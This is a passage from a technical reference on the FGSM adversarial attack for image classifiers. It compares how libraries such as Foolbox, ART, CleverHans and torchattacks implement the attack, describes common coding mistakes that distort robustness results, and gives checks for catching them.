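The useful result of the search is the distance between the original and the changed image. By default, Foolbox 2 measures this as the mean squared change, which for the toy model is about 0.0012 instead of 0.034. To get a number comparable to ε, a user has to choose the L-infinity distance, as one of the examples does. The distance is 0 if the model was already wrong and infinite if the attack failed. A single failure therefore makes the average infinite, which may be why the example prints the median.

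A typical distance can't be turned into an accuracy at fixed ε, because it hides how the distances are spread out. Suppose model A misclassifies half of its images after a step of 0.01 and the other half after a step of 0.19, while model B misclassifies every image after a step of exactly 0.10. The average is 0.10 for both. At ε = 0.05, model A has 50% robust accuracy and model B has 100%. At ε = 0.15, model A still has 50% and model B has 0%. (This assumes that a larger step in the same direction also succeeds.)

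A researcher could calculate accuracy at a chosen ε by counting the images whose distance exceeds it. But a deep network may misclassify an image after a step of 0.04 and classify it correctly again after a step of 0.10. That image counts as fooled within 0.10 in the search, but as a failed attack under ordinary FGSM at ε = 0.10. Accuracy calculated from the search can therefore be slightly lower than accuracy under ordinary FGSM. To run an ordinary fixed-size attack in Foolbox 2, the user can replace the 1,000 step sizes with a list of one, such as `epsilons=[0.1]`, and count the failures.

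### Foolbox 3

Foolbox 3 made FGSM a fixed-size attack. Foolbox's *Adding Adversarial Attacks* groups it with PGD, separate from attacks such as Carlini–Wagner that look for the smallest change. The user passes ε when calling the attack, as one number or a list.

The call returns the attack's raw images, versions clipped so that no change exceeds ε, and a flag for each image showing whether the attack succeeded. For FGSM without a random start, the raw and clipped images should be the same, since the step never exceeds ε. Clipping matters more for attacks whose changes can exceed ε.

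Foolbox's *single_attack_pytorch_resnet18.py* runs PGD at 13 values of ε from 0 to 1 and uses the flags to calculate robust accuracy at each value, as one minus the share of successful attacks. The same code works for FGSM. The example then classifies the clipped images again to check the accuracy, and prints the size of each change to an image to check it against the limit ε.

Old Foolbox 2 scripts stop with an error in version 3 instead of silently switching from the search to the fixed-size attack. Foolbox 2 creates the attack with `FGSM(fmodel)`, but the version 3 documentation lists only one argument for creating it, the keyword `random_start`. A paper that cites "FGSM from Foolbox" without a version could mean either attack.

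### ART's search and random starts

ART's FGSM class can either take a fixed step or search for the smallest step that works. Normally `eps` is the size of the step. If the user sets `minimal=True`, the search increases the step by `eps_step` at each attempt, up to a maximum of `eps`. With `eps_step=0.1`, the search on the toy model would stop at its first attempt and report 0.1, three times the smallest step that works. With `eps_step=0.001`, it would report 0.034, like Foolbox 2. Because the result depends on `eps_step`, that value should be reported with any smallest distance from ART.

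In the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, `num_random_init` sets how many times the attack starts from a random point within ε of the original input. At 0, the attack starts from the original input, as ordinary FGSM does. Foolbox 3 has an on/off setting for a random start. Torchattacks puts random starts in separate classes, `RFGSM` and `FFGSM`, so users can't turn one on by accident in its plain `FGSM` class.

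An early script for ART, also reproduced by Snyk, adds a random start to FGSM. It moves every input value by a small amount α in a random direction, then takes an FGSM step of ε − α, so no value changes by more than ε in total. The script passes clipping limits directly to the attack, whereas ART 1.x reads them from the wrapper.

Several ART tests put the classifier inside a second wrapper that estimates the gradient by querying the model, then run `FastGradientMethod` on the wrapped classifier. The attack code is the same, but the signs of the estimated gradient can differ from those of the exact gradient. This attack has less access to the model than ordinary FGSM, so a report of its score should name the wrapper as well as the attack.

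### Matching the settings

The following calls run untargeted FGSM with ε = 0.1 on a PyTorch model that returns logits and takes inputs between 0 and 1. For ART, the model is already wrapped with `clip_values=(0, 1)` and cross-entropy loss, and the inputs and labels are NumPy arrays.

```python
# CleverHans 4
adv = fast_gradient_method(model, x, 0.1, np.inf,
                           clip_min=0, clip_max=1, y=y)

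# Foolbox 3
fmodel = foolbox.PyTorchModel(model, bounds=(0, 1))
_, adv, success = foolbox.attacks.FGSM()(fmodel, x, y, epsilons=0.1)

# ART
adv = FastGradientMethod(classifier, eps=0.1).generate(x_np, y=y_np)

# torchattacks
adv = torchattacks.FGSM(model, eps=0.1)(x, y)
```

All four calls pass the true labels, although CleverHans and ART would run without them. On a deterministic model, the images should agree up to rounding error, except where a gradient is so close to zero that rounding changes its sign. Foolbox also returns success flags, while users of the other three have to classify the changed images themselves to get robust accuracy.

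## Which coding mistakes change an FGSM result, and how can they be caught?

With matching settings, the libraries' FGSM implementations give the same results in practice. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 attack implementations from six libraries and the attacks' original authors. Five of the libraries had an L-infinity FGSM: CleverHans, Foolbox, ART, torchattacks and DeepRobust. On each of five models for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, all five versions had the same success rate and needed equally large changes to fool the model. The only clear difference was speed, with torchattacks taking about a quarter as long as the others on the undefended model.

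A wrong FGSM result is therefore more likely to come from an FGSM written from scratch, or from the user's own code for preparing the inputs, picking the label, setting the model's mode and saving the images.

### Epsilon in the wrong units

The MNIST network in the PyTorch tutorial takes normalised inputs, in which black is −0.42 and white is 2.82. If a programmer adds a step of ε = 0.3 directly to these values, the step in pixel terms is 0.3 × 0.3081, or 0.092. The attack is then less than a third of its stated size, and robust accuracy comes out too high. Based on the tutorial's February 2026 figures, this mistake could raise robust accuracy from about 14% to almost 90%.

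Clipping the normalised values to between 0 and 1 has the opposite effect and will usually lower accuracy. A normalised value of 0 is a pixel value of 0.13, and a normalised value of 1 is a pixel value of 0.44. Black pixels therefore become dark grey, white pixels become mid-grey, and the picture loses more than two thirds of its contrast, even at ε = 0. A white pixel moves by 0.56, which exceeds the stated limit of 0.3. Code with both mistakes can produce a believable accuracy because the errors partly cancel.

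| ε in the code | Scale of the inputs | Step on a 0–1 scale | Step in grey levels (0–255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 to 1 | 0.3 | 76.5 |
| 0.3 | Normalised MNIST | 0.092 | 23.6 |
| 0.01 | −1 to 1 (TensorFlow tutorial) | 0.005 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 0 to 255 | 0.031 | 8 |

Copying ε from a paper can also make an attack far too strong. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) gives ε in grey levels, from 2 to 16. If someone passes 16 to code that expects inputs between 0 and 1, clipping sets every pixel value with a nonzero gradient to 0 or 1, and accuracy collapses.

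The PyTorch tutorial avoids these problems by converting the image back to pixel values before the step. The other remedy is to put the normalisation inside the model:

```python
model = torch.nn.Sequential(
    transforms.Normalize((0.1307,), (0.3081,)), net).eval()
```

The data loader must then stop normalising, or the network will receive inputs normalised twice. Both remedies put ε and the clipping limits on the pixel scale. Neither changes the direction of the FGSM step, since the gradient has the same signs on both scales. They do change the direction of the L2 fast gradient step if the colour channels have different standard deviations, because that method uses the sizes of the gradients.

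### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3, an image classifier, on a mixture of ordinary and FGSM images from ImageNet. It classified 76.6% of the unchanged validation images correctly, but 88.7% of the same images after an FGSM attack with ε = 8 grey levels. The attack must have changed the network's prediction from wrong to right for at least 12 in every 100 images.

Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. They argue that a one-step attack computed from the true label changes the image in a simple, predictable way, and that a network trained on such images can learn to infer the label from the change. They also trained and tested a network with a one-step attack that does not use the true label and instead targets the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. Accuracy was 77.3% on unchanged images and 73.4% at ε = 8, so the attack no longer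 raised accuracy.

Leaking can be hard to notice. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the adversarially trained MNIST network from the original FGSM paper and found that it leaked 79 labels among 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. Total accuracy still fell because the attack caused many more errors than that.

Kurakin and colleagues advise replacing the true label with the model's prediction, as CleverHans and ART do by default. But this changes nothing for images that the model already classifies correctly, and it can cause the attack to correct some misclassified ones. It is safer to count an initially misclassified image as an error without attacking it, as the PyTorch tutorial does. Robust accuracy then can't exceed clean accuracy, and the choice between true and predicted labels no longer matters. A model trained on FGSM images may still recognise the perturbation pattern in the remaining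 images, so it also needs a test with another attack. Kurakin and colleagues found that label leaking disappeared with iterative attacks.

### The wrong sign in a targeted attack

A targeted attack has to subtract the step instead of adding it. In *Adversarial examples*, a thread on the fast.ai forum, a programmer described an FGSM implementation that never fooled the model. The attack probably failed because the listed steps compute the loss for the wrong class and then add the perturbation, which makes that class less likely.

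On the three-input toy model, a targeted attack on class 0 with ε = 0.1 should lower the score from 0.2 to −0.4. With the wrong sign, the score rises to 0.8 and the model becomes more confident in the correct class. Robust accuracy is then too high and can even exceed clean accuracy. Printing the loss before and after the step exposes the mistake, because the loss should normally rise in an untargeted attack and fall in a targeted one.

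### Gradients that vanish

FGSM returns the original image if the gradient is zero, because the sign of zero is zero. This can happen when a model is very confident. Multiplying all the toy model's weights and its constant term by 100, for example, changes none of its predictions but raises the example input's score from 0.2 to 20. The probability of class 1 is then so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. A loss computed from that probability has a gradient of zero, so the model looks robust to FGSM, even though the usual step of 0.1 would flip the label by taking the score from 20 to −40.

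Computing the loss from the logits, without turning them into probabilities, fixes this. For the toy model, the negative of the score would work, since its gradient has the right signs at any level of confidence. With several classes, a common choice is the largest wrong logit minus the correct one.

In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) rebuilt defensive distillation, a training method that saturates a network's last layer, and attacked the resulting MNIST network with PGD. Robust accuracy was 95% with the original loss and 1% when the attack used the logits. Switching to APGD, a stronger version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, didn't solve the problem by itself. Accuracy was still 99% with cross-entropy loss, but 0% with a loss based on differences between logits.

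A related mistake is to pass PyTorch's `F.cross_entropy` the outputs of a model that already ends in a softmax layer. The function expects logits and applies softmax again. The program runs without an error, but the gradient passes through the model's saturated softmax layer.

Leaving out the sign function can also make the step too small. Pintor and colleagues describe a defence that its developers tested with their own implementation of PGD, which used the raw gradient instead of its sign. The gradients were so small that the attack made little progress, and robust accuracy was 77%. It fell to 1% when Pintor and colleagues restored the sign function and doubled the number of steps to 100.

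### Dropout and batch normalisation in training mode

If dropout stays on during an attack, the code computes the gradient for one random version of the network and then classifies the changed image with another. This weakens the attack, but it also lowers the network's ordinary accuracy, so the measured robust accuracy can be too high or too low and will vary from run to run.

Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network. In training mode it uses the mean and variance of the current batch, so the prediction for one image depends on the other images in the batch. PyTorch also updates the layer's stored averages on every forward pass in this mode, so running the attack changes the model.

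To avoid attacking a model in training mode, a programmer can call `model.eval()` first, as PyTorch's tutorial does for its dropout layers. This call leaves gradients on, so FGSM still works. To check whether dropout is still active, the programmer can classify the same batch twice and compare the logits. Batch normalisation in training mode can pass that test, so the programmer can also compare an image's logits when it is classified alone and as part of a batch.

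### Rounding to 8 bits

On a 0–1 scale, one level of an ordinary image file is 1/255, or about 0.0039. If the original pixels are whole levels, saving the changed image with normal rounding erases any step smaller than half a level, about 0.002. An attack with ε = 0.0015 may therefore fool the model in memory but have no effect after saving. Rounding can also enlarge bigger steps. The panda picture's ε of 0.007 is 1.8 levels, which rounds up to 2, or 0.0078.

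Converting a NumPy array straight to 8-bit integers cuts off the fraction instead of rounding. Adding 0.6 to a whole-number pixel value then has no effect, while subtracting 0.6 lowers it by 1.

Anyone who wants to measure robustness to image files should choose ε as a whole number of levels, such as 8/255, round the pixel values before converting them to 8-bit integers, and save the images in a lossless format such as PNG. The program should then reload the files before classifying them. For a benchmark that works on arrays in memory, it is simpler not to save the images in 8 bits.

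### How common is faulty attack code?

*A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* (Carlini, 2019) examined a platform that reimplemented many published attacks and defences. DEEPSEC's developers reported that FGSM succeeded on 30.4% of MNIST images at ε = 0.3, but Carlini's own version reached 66% on the same model. For JSMA, an attack that changes only a few pixels, the platform's success rate was 76%, compared with 95% for CleverHans. Carlini studied four attacks and one defence, and found at least one significant flaw in each.

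Carlini also ran the platform's FGSM code 16 times and got an average success rate of 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. Plain FGSM on a fixed model and fixed images should give the same result every time, so this much variation is a warning sign.

An early draft of the critique shows how to tell a faulty attack from a robust model. Carlini copied the model's weights from PyTorch into TensorFlow, confirmed that the two versions agreed on every training and test example, and attacked the TensorFlow version with CleverHans. The attack succeeded 61% of the time, and the original PyTorch model also misclassified 61% of the adversarial images. So the model was vulnerable and the fault was in the platform's attack code, though Carlini could not find the exact error.

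*AttackBench* covers far more code. Cinà and colleagues report five programming errors and describe three, all of which crash the program under certain conditions. Those three affect DeepFool in torchattacks, the FMN attack in Foolbox, and the original code for another attack, but not FGSM.

Differences that don't cause a crash are harder to spot. Cinà and colleagues score each attack by its "optimality", which compares the size of the changes it needs with the smallest found by any attack in the benchmark. In the L1 tests on CIFAR-10, the original APGD code scored 90.9% and ART's version about 26%. They traced the gap to ART's default of five random starting points instead of one, which made it use up its allowance of model runs too early. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a later summary by Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), advises users to audit attack code before relying on it.

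Some rows in the benchmark's tables also need careful reading. In the main L-infinity tests on CIFAR-10, APGD from torchattacks made one forward pass and no backward pass, and its "success rate" equalled the model's ordinary error rate, so no attack took place. Those rows still have optimality scores of 56% to 66%, although an attack that does nothing should score 0 by the benchmark's definition. The FGSM rows don't have this problem, since every version made 20 backward passes.

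Agreement between libraries doesn't prove that their shared method is right. ART and Foolbox had the same L1 scores for the fast gradient method, to the nearest percentage point. On GitHub, ego-thales disputes ART's version of that attack in *L¹ FGM is wrong + extend to all p >= 1*. In a first reply, a maintainer left the question open and asked which version the literature uses.

### FGSM as the only attack

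Bug-free FGSM code can still produce a misleading result if FGSM is the only evidence that a model is robust. The main reason is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless to an attacker but small changes to the input can still fool the model.

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on images from the one-step attack towards the least likely class. Under that attack at ε = 16 grey levels, the network's accuracy was 73.9%, compared with 77.6% on unchanged images. An iterative attack towards the least likely class, with the same ε, cut accuracy to 1.5%. An ordinary network scored 0.7% under the iterative attack, so the training had given almost no protection against it.

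This problem is milder than the distilled network's vanishing gradients. Here the gradient at the original image is a poor guide for one long step, but an attacker can still succeed by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient each time. Reporting only the one-step result would have made a very fragile model look nearly unaffected.

FGSM is still useful as a quick test, as it was for the AutoAdvExBench agents. If it fools a model with a correctly measured change to the input, no stronger attack is needed to show that the model is vulnerable.

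FGSM images also transfer well between models. Kurakin and colleagues found that 56% of the FGSM images that fooled one Inception v3 network also fooled a second, separately trained copy. The figure was 46% for the basic iterative method and 13% for the iterative attack towards the least likely class. A researcher can therefore test a defended model with FGSM images made on an undefended one. If these work better than FGSM images made on the defended model itself, the defended model's gradients are probably masked.

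### Checks before reporting a result

The following code uses the `fgsm` function from the start of this reference, for inputs between 0 and 1:

```python
model.eval()
x_adv = fgsm(model, x, y, eps)
change = (x_adv - x).abs().flatten(1).amax(1)   # one value per image
print("largest change:", change.max().item())
print("unchanged images:", (change == 0).float().mean().item())
with torch.no_grad():
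    print("loss before:", F.cross_entropy(model(x), y).item())
    print("loss after:", F.cross_entropy(model(x_adv), y).item())
```

The largest pixel change should equal ε, apart from rounding error, unless clipping has reduced the change at every pixel. If a large share of images is unchanged, that suggests zero gradients. If the loss falls, that suggests the step has the wrong sign.

An attack run with ε set to 0 must reproduce the model's clean accuracy, measured separately with the original evaluation code. A lower accuracy can mean that the code clips on the wrong scale, normalises inputs twice or leaves dropout active. This check can't detect a wrong sign, a zero gradient or an ε in the wrong units, because the perturbation is zero with or without these mistakes.

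**Running FGSM with a very high ε** can reveal a coding mistake. At ε = 1 on a 0–1 scale, every pixel with a nonzero gradient becomes black or white after clipping, and accuracy should fall to around chance or below. If it stays high, the gradient may be zero or the step may have the wrong sign. Pintor and colleagues recommend a similar test, which uses an iterative attack with no limit on the change to the image. Their attack failed against the distilled network on all ten images they tried.

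Accuracy under FGSM doesn't always fall as ε increases, because a longer step can overshoot. In one-step tests by Kurakin and colleagues, an undefended network's accuracy rose from 27.2% at ε = 8 to 29.5% at ε = 16.

**Comparison with PGD.** With the same ε, loss and labels, PGD should fool at least as many images as FGSM. If it fools fewer, the PGD settings are the first thing to check. Pintor and colleagues repeated a test of one defence. The original test had used ten PGD steps of 0.003 with a limit of 0.031. The steps add up to 0.030, so the attack could not reach the limit. Robust accuracy was 48% with those settings and 0% with 100 steps.

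The mistake can also be in the library. Pintor and colleagues found that PGD in CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and torchattacks 3.2.6 returned the image from the last step even when only an earlier one had fooled the model. In their test of one defence with noisy gradients, this happened on 23% of the images. PGD can avoid this by checking the prediction after every step and keeping any image that fools the model. FGSM doesn't have this problem because it has only one step.
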